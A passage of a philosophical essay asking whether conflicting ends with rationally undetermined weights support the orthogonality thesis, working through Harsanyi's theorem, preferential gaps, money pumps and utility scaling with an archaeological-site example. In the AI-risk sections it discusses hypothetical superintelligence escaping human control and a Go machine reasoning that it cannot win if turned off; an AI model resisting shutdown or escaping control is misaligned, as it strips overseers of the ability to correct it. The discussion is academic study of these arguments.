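# Whether Underdetermined Aggregation Rules Support the Orthogonality Thesis

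## The orthogonality thesis and the argument from undetermined weights

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could have "more or less any final goal", as the philosopher Nick Bostrom put it in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom pictured intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". His examples of such goals are counting the grains of sand on Boracay, calculating digits of pi forever, and filling the future with as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is true, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and care only about one of these.

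An artificial agent might want many things at once, as human beings do. An *end* is anything an agent wants for its own sake, and its *final goal* is the single ranking of outcomes it pursues once it has combined its ends. When the ends conflict, the agent needs a rule for combining them, and some argue that reason does not dictate which rule. If that is right, the final goal is partly arbitrary, which seems to support the orthogonality thesis. Opponents answer that a few reasonable axioms of impartiality or consistency leave only one possible rule.

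### What the thesis covers

Bostrom used "intelligence" narrowly, for "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", which does not include good judgement about what to want. Bostrom also distinguished it from "rationality", which some philosophers use for something richer, and illustrated the difference with a case from Derek Parfit. Parfit imagined a hedonist who cares about future pain in the normal way unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who will therefore always choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. Parfit thought the preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the hedonist could still be a superb planner, and the thesis is only about that kind of skill. Bostrom argued similarly that even if some moral facts motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent might lack whatever faculty full understanding requires and still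 be very good at getting what it wants.

The thesis can draw on David Hume's view that beliefs never motivate action without a desire. Bostrom did not rest it on Hume, though. Even if some beliefs do motivate on their own, an agent might have standing desires strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs.

The "more or less" covers some exceptions. A very dim system may not have enough memory to hold complicated motives, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent for long. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, was blunter and called the thesis false if taken literally, since some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence and others are so complicated that they would cripple the agent, for example by requiring twenty years to check what the goal is. Armstrong excluded both kinds and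 defended the claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals. The claim is trivial for a machine programmed to maximise an explicit score over outcomes, because the programmer can change the scoring without changing the planning machinery. Neural networks and human beings have no separate component that holds their goals, so Armstrong defended the claim for them on other grounds, including the wide range of motives that human beings already have.

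### Possibility and independence

People have understood the word "orthogonal" in two ways. On the *possibility reading*, an agent could exist with almost any pairing of intelligence level and final goal. On the much stronger *independence reading*, intelligence brings no tendency towards particular goals, so learning how intelligent an agent is gives you no information about what it wants.

Bostrom's text mostly supports the possibility reading. A footnote explains that the pairings are logically possible, but that it might still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent some chosen goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in an online reference work, is equally explicit that the thesis concerns the space of possible designs and implies nothing about what anyone will build. Arbital also has a "strong form", but this is a claim about how hard the agent's thinking would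 be. If aliens offered us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. On the strong form, an agent that simply wanted paperclips could do at least as well, and would need no defect in its mind to keep wanting them.

The pseudonymous writer Arepo, in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, complained that people defend the possibility reading and then draw conclusions that only the independence reading would support. Arepo partly blamed loose wording in the founding papers. Armstrong, for instance, moves from what agents "can exist" to the claim that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on goals, which readers can easily take as a claim about likelihood. Arepo also ran two small polls. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and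 goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers that described theoretical possibility. Because the samples were small and the answers were sensitive to phrasing, the polls are evidence of little beyond confusion. That confusion had consequences if Arepo (2026) is right to recall, in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, that the thesis seemed to be one of the core motivations behind many predictions of doom.

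Most of the recent criticism targets the independence reading. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* grants that a genius paperclip maximiser exists somewhere in the space of possible minds, but disputes the assumption that such a goal would survive training, competition and self-modification. It argues that agents that value intelligence and open options for their own sake would tend to beat agents with a fixed and trivial goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further, concluding that the paperclip story is highly unrealistic because intelligence and values are never fully independent. It reasons that what an evolved organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. That seems a fair point about which goals to expect from evolved minds, but it does not show that an artificial agent with some other pairing of intelligence and values is impossible.

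How much the difference matters depends on how the thesis is used. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses it in the case for AI risk only to support the modest claim that training a system to be very good at means-end reasoning does not guarantee that it will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare. The possibility reading is enough for that claim. The case for AI risk also needs a separate premise, that it is hard to give an AI system the goals one intends and to be confident of having done so before deployment.

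### Can a clever agent reconsider its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis but object to its use in the standard case for existential risk, which they reduce to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first concerns *general* intelligence, since Bostrom defines a superintelligence as one that greatly outdoes human beings in virtually every domain of interest. That ought to include the ability to reflect on goals and revise them. The second holds for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a goal already given. Müller and Cannon argue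 that if the word keeps one meaning throughout, one of the premises is false.

Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary Go-playing machine of enormous power. Writers on AI risk expect it to have thoughts that go well beyond the game, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", but never seem to expect "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon see no principled reason to expect the first thought and rule out the second. If the machine can reason about being turned off, they argue, it should be able to go a little further and consider whether other things matter more than winning.

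In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replied that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agreed that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its goals, but asked what standard it would use. If a paperclip maximiser wonders whether to switch to preserving ecosystems, its only standard at that moment is the number of paperclips, and by that standard it will nearly always do better to keep its current goal. The exceptions are odd cases, such as a stronger agent threatening to destroy paperclips unless it switches. The Go machine can likewise consider whether keeping promises is better than breaking them, but it will conclude that it isn't, because "better" for this machine means more games won. Häggström compared this with the proposition that the moon is made of green cheese,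 which a cleverer agent is less likely to accept.

Häggström conceded that the defence collapses if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever discovers them acts on them. Häggström also admitted some circularity in having assumed that stable final goals are possible at all. Häggström doubts this combination of claims about morality, which the paper labels the Moral Realism Tall Order, but does not claim to have refuted it. Armstrong suggested picturing an agent's goal as moving through a space of possible goals while the agent reflects. The goal could come to rest almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but in only one place if the Tall Order is right, and intermediate cases are also possible. According to a footnote, even an objective morality might allow several resting places, because it might leave some ties for agents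 to break arbitrarily.

Häggström's argument seems stronger for an agent that already has a final goal. But Müller and Cannon also briefly remark that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict and they must decide which matters more. Häggström's mechanism doesn't help in that case. A paperclip maximiser can decide what it should become by counting paperclips, but an agent with two conflicting goals and no settled way of combining them would get a different answer from each goal.

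### Utility functions and the Pareto condition

Decision theorists describe preferences with a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each outcome so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers. If someone ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam as a holiday, the numbers could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. To get numbers that also show *how much* better one outcome is than another, theorists use lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a ticket with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If the traveller finds the ticket exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok, then Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in value. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75.

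The choice of 0 and 1 for the traveller's utilities was a convention, like the zero and unit of Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok comes out at 4, and the new numbers describe exactly the same preferences. Here the new utility is four times the old one plus one. In general, one can multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant without changing anything the agent would choose. The relative sizes of the gaps stay the same. In an ice cream example from Arbital's *Utility function*, the meaningful information in the numbers is that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as big as the step from no ice cream to vanilla.

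This convention causes no trouble until someone tries to add two utility functions. Suppose two travellers agree on the ranking and on the lottery. One may long to visit Cardiff, while the other merely dislikes it less than the alternatives. Their utilities can still be identical, so we cannot infer from them which traveller would gain more from going to Cardiff. The Encyclopedia concludes that, without further assumptions, utility functions allow no meaningful comparison between people. The same question arises within a single agent once each of its ends has its own utility function.

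Expected utility theory also doesn't specify which outcomes should have high utility. Under the theory, an agent should prefer the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. Tarsney notes that an agent can do this with any ranking of final outcomes. Thoma reports that theorists often read the theory's requirements as an account of taking suitable means to one's ends, whatever those may be. The doctrine behind this way of thinking is instrumentalism, which Fehige defines in *Instrumentalism* as the view that our choice of means can be more or less rational but our ends cannot.

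Almost nobody wants to give up the *Pareto condition* on combining ends. Under this condition, if every end ranks x at least as high as y, and at least one ranks x higher, then the overall ranking puts x higher. Economists apply it to groups of people. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, for example, impose it on an imaginary social planner as a test of benevolence, since the planner should respect people's preferences wherever these do not conflict. The condition is at least as easy to defend for ends within one agent. An agent that broke it would rank an outcome no lower than an alternative that served one of its ends better and none of them worse, and it is hard to see how the agent could justify this. But the condition does not determine how to rank two outcomes when the agent's ends disagree about them.

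### An agent with two ends

Suppose an agent has charge of a buried ancient site. It wants discovery, and it wants preservation, and digging destroys what it digs through. It has four options. It could excavate the whole site (a), leave the site sealed (d), or choose one of two partial digs (b and c), of which b is the more extensive. The utilities are these:

| Option | Discovery | Preservation |
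|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.68 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

The numbers have the same meaning as in the traveller example. If discovery were all that mattered, the agent would find b exactly as good as a lottery with an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of d. If preservation were all that mattered, it would find b as good as an even chance of a or d. In every pair of options, discovery favours one and preservation favours the other, so the Pareto condition does not rank any pair. Which option is best depends on how the agent combines the two ends.

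### The argument and the reply

Nobody seems to have set out the whole argument from undetermined weights in one place, so any statement of it is a reconstruction. Its parts lie in separate literatures. Binder treats a person with plural and possibly conflicting values as facing an aggregation problem, in which a single all-things-considered preference has to come out of several rankings. Walasek and Brown (2023) argue that if there is no universal scale of value, then Arrow's impossibility theorem severely limits how rational an individual's decisions can be. (Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of merging several people's rankings into one can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions.) The conclusion about orthogonality comes from the debate over AI. Put together, the argument runs:

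1. An intelligent agent can have several ends that conflict.
2. To be coherent, such an agent must combine its ends into one ranking of outcomes, which is then its final goal.
3. Rationality does not fix the *aggregation rule*, the function that takes the agent's ends and returns the overall ranking. Different rules satisfy everything that rationality requires.
4. So the final goal is arbitrary: equally rational agents with the same ends can arrive at different final goals.
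5. So intelligence does not settle what an agent's final goal will be, and this supports the orthogonality thesis.

Premise 1 should be uncontroversial. Premise 2 is more open to dispute, because it assumes that a rational agent must be able to compare every pair of outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers deny this, holding that rationality constrains the judgements an agent makes but does not require it to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists require only that an agent be able to fill any gaps in its preferences without becoming incoherent. An agent in charge of the site could then be rational and have no view about whether b is better than c, though it will eventually have to do something with the site.

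Premise 3 concerns the weights. A *weight* is the number by which one multiplies an end's utility before adding the utilities together, so an option's overall score is w × (its discovery utility) + v × (its preservation utility). The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that a coherent overall ranking that satisfies a Pareto condition must take this form. Peitler and Schlag point out that the theorem does not identify the weights. An advocate of premise 3 will say that it leaves them open because there are no further rational grounds for choosing them. Whether 5 follows from 4 is a separate question, since a fixed rule would still give different final goals to agents with different ends.

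The opposing argument accepts premises 1 and 2 and continues differently:

1. A rational agent's aggregation rule must meet further conditions. One is *anonymity*, on which swapping which end has which preferences leaves the overall ranking unchanged. Others govern how the ranking may vary with the *menu*, the set of options actually available.
2. Together with coherence and the Pareto condition, these axioms admit exactly one rule.
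3. So equally rational agents with the same ends, facing the same situation, will arrive at the same final goal.
4. So conflict among an agent's ends gives no support to the orthogonality thesis.

The second step has mathematical support. Peitler and Schlag start from Harsanyi's weighted sum and add axioms until only one set of weights is left, and they apply the result both to groups and to a single person whose preferences change over time. But they derive two different rules from two slightly different sets of axioms, so anyone who uses such a theorem against premise 3 has to show that reason requires its particular axioms. Anonymity needs that defence more than most axioms do. It is an attractive demand on a planner who must be fair to several people, but it is not obvious that an agent must treat its own wish for discovery with the same fairness. The philosopher Steve Petersen argues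 more ambitiously that coherence pushes a capable agent towards including the ends of others among its own.

Premise 3 concerns rationality and Bostrom's thesis concerns intelligence, so showing that rationality leaves the weights open would also help the thesis more than showing that it fixes them would hurt it. If even full rationality leaves the weights open, then skill at prediction and planning, which is part of rationality, leaves them open too. A proof that full rationality fixes the weights would not so easily show that intelligence does. Parfit's hedonist plans brilliantly but, if Parfit is right, is irrational about Tuesdays. An agent might similarly plan brilliantly but weigh discovery against preservation irrationally. To use the uniqueness theorems against Bostrom, an opponent would have to show that ignoring the axioms makes an agent less able to get things done in some way.

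## What coherence requires when ends conflict

The argument from undetermined weights assumes that a coherent agent must combine its conflicting ends into one ranking of outcomes. That assumption needs defending, because an agent can coherently want two things that cannot both happen. For example, someone with job offers in two cities can reasonably keep wanting both jobs.

Edvardsson Björnberg (2009), in *What Relations Can Hold among Goals, and Why Does It Matter?*, argues that what coherence requires of conflicting goals depends on whether goals are more like desires or intentions. I can desire to visit the city hall tonight while knowing I won't go, but I normally can't intend to go while knowing that. Edvardsson Björnberg thinks goals commit people to action much as intentions do, so conflicts between goals cause more trouble than conflicts between desires. Even so, conflicting goals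 are not always irrational. People often can't tell in advance whether two goals will conflict, and anyone determined to rule out conflict would have to avoid every goal that involved a real commitment. Ends seem closer to desires, so the agent in charge of the buried site can want both discovery and preservation without any fault in its reasoning.

Another reason for doubt is that some pairs of options may have no correct ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* discusses Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and an equally successful one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, but they don't seem exactly equal either. If they were, any small improvement to the legal career, such as a slightly higher salary, would make it better than the musical one, and it doesn't seem to.

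Raz concluded that the two careers are incomparable. Ruth Chang thinks such options can be comparable in a fourth way, which Chang calls being "on a par". Chang's example is Mozart and Michelangelo, neither of whom seems more creative than the other. We can imagine a line of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. One small step along the line could hardly make a comparable pair incomparable, so Chang concludes that Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo too. John Broome treats these cases as vagueness, in which it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Donald Regan thinks that one option is always better or the two are precisely equal, and that people misjudge complicated comparisons.

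These are views about what is valuable, and whichever is correct, an agent could lack a preference between two options. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, calls this a *preferential gap* and distinguishes it from indifference by the same test of small improvements. An agent indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if someone adds a dollar to it. An agent with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference if someone adds a dollar to the egg.

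### Can others exploit an agent with gaps?

*Completeness*, the axiom that rules out preferential gaps, is one of four axioms behind expected utility theory. The others are:

- transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z;
- independence: giving two lotteries the same extra chance of some third prize does not change which is better;
- continuity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some lottery between x and z is better than y, and some other lottery between them is worse than y.

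John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit a utility function exactly when they satisfy all four.

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that theorems show any agent whose preferences don't fit a utility function is liable to pursue a *dominated strategy*. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better by at least one of the agent's own standards and worse by none. Thornley checked the theorems they cite and found none that supports the claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about dominated strategies. The Complete Class Theorem does concern dominated policies, but it assumes that preferences are complete.

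The case for completeness then rests on *money pumps*, sequences of trades that leave an agent worse off by its own standards. Suppose the agent at the site has a permit for the smaller partial dig, c, and has a preferential gap between c and the larger one, b. An official offers to exchange the permit for one that allows b, and the agent accepts. The official then offers a permit for a clumsier version of c, which would yield the same discoveries but damage slightly more of the site. If the agent has no preference between this and b either, it may accept again and end up with a worse version of the permit it started with.

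Thornley replies that the agent need not make the second exchange. It can adopt a policy of never taking an option it thinks worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up c, it will then refuse the clumsier version and keep b. This policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

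*Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent* recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the coherence arguments, asked Thornley for an example of something that such an agent would actually do. The permits provide one. An agent that gave up c for b will refuse to trade b for the clumsier dig, but it might have accepted that trade if it had started with b and never had the chance of c. No utility function over the three permits fits this behaviour, because the first trade would require b to be at least as good as c, and the second would require the clumsier dig to be at least as good as b, yet the agent thinks the clumsier dig is worse than c. Even so, the agent never ends up with anything worse than an option it gave up.

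In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) argue that gaps leave an agent worse off in another way. They imagine sharing a pizza and receiving random offers to exchange it, which either of them can veto. Wentworth ranks pepperoni first, then mushroom, then anchovy, while Lorell ranks anchovy first, then pepperoni, then mushroom. Together they behave like one agent with preferential gaps. Wentworth vetoes any exchange of mushroom for anchovy, and Lorell vetoes any exchange of anchovy for pepperoni. But they could agree beforehand to give up each of these vetoes with a certain probability. With the right probabilities, they would end up with anchovy as often as before, mushroom less often and pepperoni more often. Both would be better off, since both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Giving up the vetoes also fills the gaps, so they conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences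 has an incentive to complete them.

The veto rule causes the loss in this example, but an agent with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to use that rule. Sami Petersen proposes a different one in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). The agent looks ahead at whole plans, rules out any plan that is worse than one that is or was available to it, and picks freely among the rest. Petersen proved that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when it is uncertain what will happen. He adapted the rule from one in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) by Richard Bradley, who denies that rationality requires complete preferences. Seamus Bradley reaches a similar conclusion in *Pick the sugar*, using a puzzle about choosing between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari.

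In a comment under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that this only moves the completion to the beginning, because the agent picks a plan and from then on acts as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's article likens such an agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule has set off towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule was equally free to set off towards the water.

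Thornley and Petersen seem to have the stronger argument in the dispute about losses. If so, a coherent agent may combine its ends into one ranking but does not have to, and the argument from undetermined weights requires too much at this step. This doesn't help the view that reason determines a single answer, since the mule could rationally have gone either way. Wentworth and Lorell's argument wouldn't provide a single answer either, because it leaves the exact terms of the contract to bargaining, and different terms can produce different complete rankings.

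### Harsanyi's theorem for a single agent

If the agent does have complete preferences, and they also satisfy the other three axioms and the Pareto condition, then by Harsanyi's 1955 theorem its overall utility is a weighted sum of its ends' utilities. Harsanyi was writing about a society of individuals. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* replaces the society with a single AI, and we can also replace the individuals with ends. The theorem requires each end's preferences to satisfy the expected-utility axioms too. The Pareto condition must cover lotteries as well as guaranteed outcomes, and it must require the overall ranking to rank two lotteries equally whenever every end does.

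*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) gives a proof that needs very little mathematics. Its example is dividing fruit between two people, but the proof works just as well for the buried site. The proof starts with two imaginary outcomes. In one, a scanner reveals everything on the site without disturbing the ground, so discovery and preservation both have a utility of 1. In the other, a flood destroys the site before anyone has studied it, so both have a utility of 0. By the Pareto condition, every other outcome ranks between these two, so we can set the overall utility at 1 for the scanner and 0 for the flood.

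Let w be the overall utility of excavating the whole site (a), so that the agent finds option a as good as a lottery that gives the scanner with probability w and the flood otherwise. Let v be the overall utility of leaving the site sealed (d). The proof shows how to calculate the overall utility of any other option from its utilities for the two ends. For option b, those utilities are 0.8 and 0.5.

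1. Imagine an outcome that is as good as b for discovery but preserves nothing. As far as discovery goes, it is exactly as good as an 80% chance of a and a 20% chance of the flood. Preservation is at 0 in all of these outcomes. By the Pareto condition the agent must be indifferent overall, so the imagined outcome has an overall utility of 0.8w.
2. By the same reasoning, an outcome that is as good as b for preservation but yields no discoveries has an overall utility of 0.5v.
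3. Now compare two coin tosses. One gives b on heads and the flood on tails. The other gives the outcome from step 1 on heads and the outcome from step 2 on tails. Both tosses have an expected utility of 0.4 for discovery and 0.25 for preservation, so the agent must be indifferent between them.
4. The expected overall utility of the toss involving b is half the utility of b. That of the other toss is half of 0.8w + 0.5v. These must be equal, so the overall utility of b is 0.8w + 0.5v.

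The same steps work for every other outcome. For the scanner they give w + v = 1, so v = 1 − w.

The proof does not determine the value of w, which describes how the agent already feels about full excavation compared with the scanner and the flood. The Pareto condition allows any value strictly between 0 and 1. The value must be more than 0 because excavation is better than the flood for discovery and no worse for preservation, and less than 1 because excavation is worse than the scanner for preservation and no better for discovery.

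A critic of the theorem might object to step 3. The toss involving b leaves both ends with nothing half the time, whereas the other toss always does something for one of them. An agent that especially disliked failing at everything might prefer the other toss, although neither end on its own gives it a reason to. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the Pareto condition for certain outcomes but reject it under uncertainty. However, small departures from the condition make little difference. Nascimento (2025) proved in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if an overall utility function violates the Pareto conditions by at most a given amount, it differs from some weighted sum by at most half that amount.

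Coulhon and Mongin (1989) pointed out that Harsanyi's original proof was faulty and gave a simple, general proof of the theorem. A more important limitation is that the theorem concerns one fixed set of utility functions. Mongin (1994) reports a complaint by the economist Amartya Sen that a proper foundation for utilitarianism would fix the weights independently of the individual utilities. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't do this. If the agent at the site came to think that partial digs preserve more of value than it had supposed, its new overall ranking would have to be a weighted sum of its new utilities, but under the theorem it could also adopt new weights.

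### The range of coherent weights

With weight w on discovery and 1 − w on preservation, the overall utility of a is w, that of b is 0.5 + 0.3w, that of c is 0.68 − 0.08w, and that of d is 1 − w. For four different agents this gives:

| Weight on discovery (w) | a | b | c | d | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.664 | 0.80 | d |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.648 | 0.60 | c |
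| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.632 | 0.40 | b |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.616 | 0.20 | a |

We can find the exact boundaries by working out where two options tie. Leaving the site sealed is best if w is below about 0.348. The smaller partial dig is best from there up to about 0.474, the larger one up to about 0.714, and full excavation above that. Every one of these agents is coherent. They can agree about everything the digs would find and destroy, and they have the same two ends, yet one will leave the site untouched and another will dig up all of it. (The boundaries are specific to the scales on which we measured the two utilities, since doubling all the discovery utilities has the same effect as doubling the weight on discovery.)

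Agents with preferential gaps have even more freedom. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extended the theorem to cover them in *Harsanyi’s Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, and found that the overall preferences then correspond to a set of weighted sums. Suppose the agent prefers one option to another only if its weighted sum is higher for every w from 0.4 to 0.6. It will reject a and d, but it will have no preference between b and c. Raising the discovery utility of b from 0.8 to 0.81 won't change that, just as a slightly higher salary didn't settle the choice between the law and the clarinet. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) studies a further Pareto principle for such preferences, which prevents the overall preferences from ignoring any combination of the individual utility functions. Some weighted sum must represent each combination, but the result again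 establishes only that suitable weights exist, so the agent still has to get them from another source.

### Starting from wasted opportunities

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the agent's overall preferences already obey the axioms, so it gives an agent whose preferences violate them no reason to change. *A fungibility theorem* (Stiennon, 2013) presents a theorem of Armstrong's that drops this assumption. A *policy* is a complete plan for what to do given anything the agent might observe, and it is *Pareto optimal* if no other available policy does at least as well for every end and better for at least one. The theorem requires that the agent can mix policies, so that for any two policies and any probability, there is a third whose expected utility for each end is the corresponding weighted average of theirs. An agent that can toss a suitably weighted coin meets this condition. The theorem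 then shows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the ends, with no negative weights and at least one positive one.

In the proof, each policy is a point on a graph, with discovery utility on the horizontal axis and preservation utility on the vertical axis. Because the agent can mix policies, the points it can reach form a region with no dents or holes. If c is Pareto optimal, this region does not overlap with the region above and to the right of c, where every point is better than c for both ends. The hyperplane separation theorem implies that a straight line separates the two regions, or a hyperplane if there are more than two ends. The slope of the line is the rate at which the agent should be willing to trade preservation for discovery, which gives the ratio of the weights.

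Many such lines pass through c. Going from d to c, the agent loses about 0.53 units of preservation for each unit of discovery it gains, and going from c to b, it loses 0.9. Any line through c with a slope between these two keeps the regions apart. The two slopes correspond to w = 0.348 and w = 0.474, the limits of the range where c is best.

The theorem does rule out some choices. Suppose there were a fifth option with a utility of 0.4 for discovery and 0.75 for preservation. None of the original four options is at least as good for both ends. But a lottery with a two-thirds chance of c and a one-third chance of d has the same expected discovery utility, 0.4, and a higher expected preservation utility, about 0.79. Choosing the fifth option would therefore waste an opportunity, and no value of w makes it the best. Stiennon argues that an agent that wastes opportunities like this can always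 adopt a weighted sum that serves at least one of its ends better and none of them worse. There may be many such sums.

One reader objected that a weighted sum can be disastrous when ends depend on one another. Someone with no supplies might have to choose between 100 units each of food and water and 1,000 units of only one, whichever has the greater weight. A weighted sum would favour the 1,000 units, and the person would die after about a day instead of surviving for about 100. One reply is that food and water are means to survival, which is the real end. The theorem also applies only if the agent would want to maximise the expected value of each end with the others held fixed, and an agent with no water wouldn't want to do that for food. The objector accepted this but wondered whether values such as one's own happiness and everyone's total happiness meet the condition, and another comment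 in the exchange expressed doubt that they do. Discovery and preservation might also fail to meet it, if the main point of preserving remains were to check earlier discoveries against them. In that case no value of w would describe the agent properly, and it would have to describe its ends differently before adding them up.

### Whether the weights may change with the options

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on decision theory, raised a different problem under Stiennon's post. A decision procedure could pick a Pareto-optimal outcome from every menu without maximising any single weighted sum, because its choices from different menus might imply different weights. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, two standard rules for bargaining, behave this way. At the site, an agent might pick c from the full menu but pick a if only a and b were available. Each choice is Pareto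 optimal on its menu, but choosing c implies that w is at most 0.474, while choosing a over b implies that w is at least 0.714.

Stiennon agreed, but replied that an agent with beliefs about which menus it will face can assess its procedure as a whole. Suppose the agent at the site thinks the two menus are equally likely. Its procedure has an expected utility of 0.8 for discovery (the average of 0.6 and 1) and 0.34 for preservation (the average of 0.68 and 0). Picking b from either menu would give 0.8 for discovery and 0.5 for preservation. Changing its weights between menus therefore lowers expected preservation without raising expected discovery. That is a good reason to use the same w throughout, but it doesn't favour any particular w, since an agent that always uses 0.2 avoids this waste just as well as one that always uses 0.6.

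Dai answered that the weights would still depend on circumstances, but now through the agent's beliefs. The procedure could settle on different weights if the agent expected different menus, so no single weighted sum would reproduce the procedure across all the beliefs the agent might have. Stiennon acknowledged a related difficulty in an addendum to the post. The set of weighted sums that would improve on an agent's present policy depends on the agent's beliefs, and it is unclear whether the agent should identify them using its current beliefs or the ones it held before.

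Another reader thought the weights could be settled before anyone looks at the options. Suppose two people pool their money to buy a ticket in a lottery with exotic animals as prizes. They could put their utilities on a common scale and weight them by how much each person paid, give all the weight to the one they agree has much better taste in animals, or arm-wrestle for it. The separating hyperplane argument allows all of these, although ignoring one person completely could break ties in a way that violates the Pareto condition.

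Dai also questioned whether the weights are useful. Two people could find all their Pareto-optimal options, choose one by a bargaining rule, calculate the weights that would have led to the same choice, and give those weights to a machine, which would then repeat a decision they had already made. The reader with the lottery example conceded that the theorem offers no guidance about the weights except that they should not be negative. This reader saw the theorem as valuable because it shows that once people have found a solution they can both accept, a single agent could act on it using some set of weights.

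## Putting different ends on a common scale

If coherence leaves the weights open, instructing an agent to weight every end equally doesn't settle what it should do, because the result depends on the units used for each end. At the buried site, with discovery utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, weights of 0.5 each for discovery and preservation make the larger partial dig (b) the best option. A discovery scale from 0 to 10 would describe the same preferences equally well. Adding the rescaled discovery utilities to the unchanged preservation utilities gives full excavation (a) a total of 10, against 8.5 for b, 6.68 for the smaller dig (c) and 1 for leaving the site sealed (d), so the agent would now dig up everything.

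### Units and weights

Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014), in *Loudness*, showed that choosing a unit and choosing a weight are the same choice. They considered a powerful AI system that is unsure which of several moralities it ought to follow. Such a system could multiply an option's utility under each morality by the probability that the morality is correct, and add up the results. Its choice would depend on the units, just as at the site.

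The derivation works equally well for ends. Let U be an option's discovery utility in any unit we like, let m be the lowest discovery utility, and let r be the range, meaning the gap between the lowest and the highest. The rescaled utility N = (U − m)/r then runs from 0 to 1. Since U = rN + m, a weight of w on discovery contributes this much to the option's total:

wU = (w × r)N + wm

The last term is the same for every option, so it can't affect the choice. If preservation has weight v and range s, its contribution is v × s times its own rescaled utility, plus another constant. Only the ratio of w × r to v × s matters. Dividing by their sum gives the share of the weight that discovery has on the 0-to-1 scales:

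(w × r) / (w × r + v × s)

Fallenstein and Stiennon call the corresponding number for a morality its *loudness*. With equal weights and the 0-to-10 scale, the loudness of discovery is 5/5.5, or about 0.91, well above the 0.714 at which full excavation becomes the best option. If the agent doubled all the discovery utilities and halved the weight on discovery, the loudness and the agent's behaviour would stay the same. Loudness also depends on the decision to stretch every utility function from 0 to 1. With a different standard, the same behaviour would correspond to a different loudness.

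Fallenstein and Stiennon considered the objection that the two factors shouldn't be merged because probabilities mean something by themselves. We have views about how likely a moral theory is to be true, and evidence can change them. They replied that we have much less idea how strong one morality's preferences are compared with another's, so the product is still partly arbitrary. The objection is weaker still for ends. An agent that wants both discovery and preservation isn't wondering which is correct, so it has no probabilities to start from and both factors are undetermined.

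### Six ways to choose the scale

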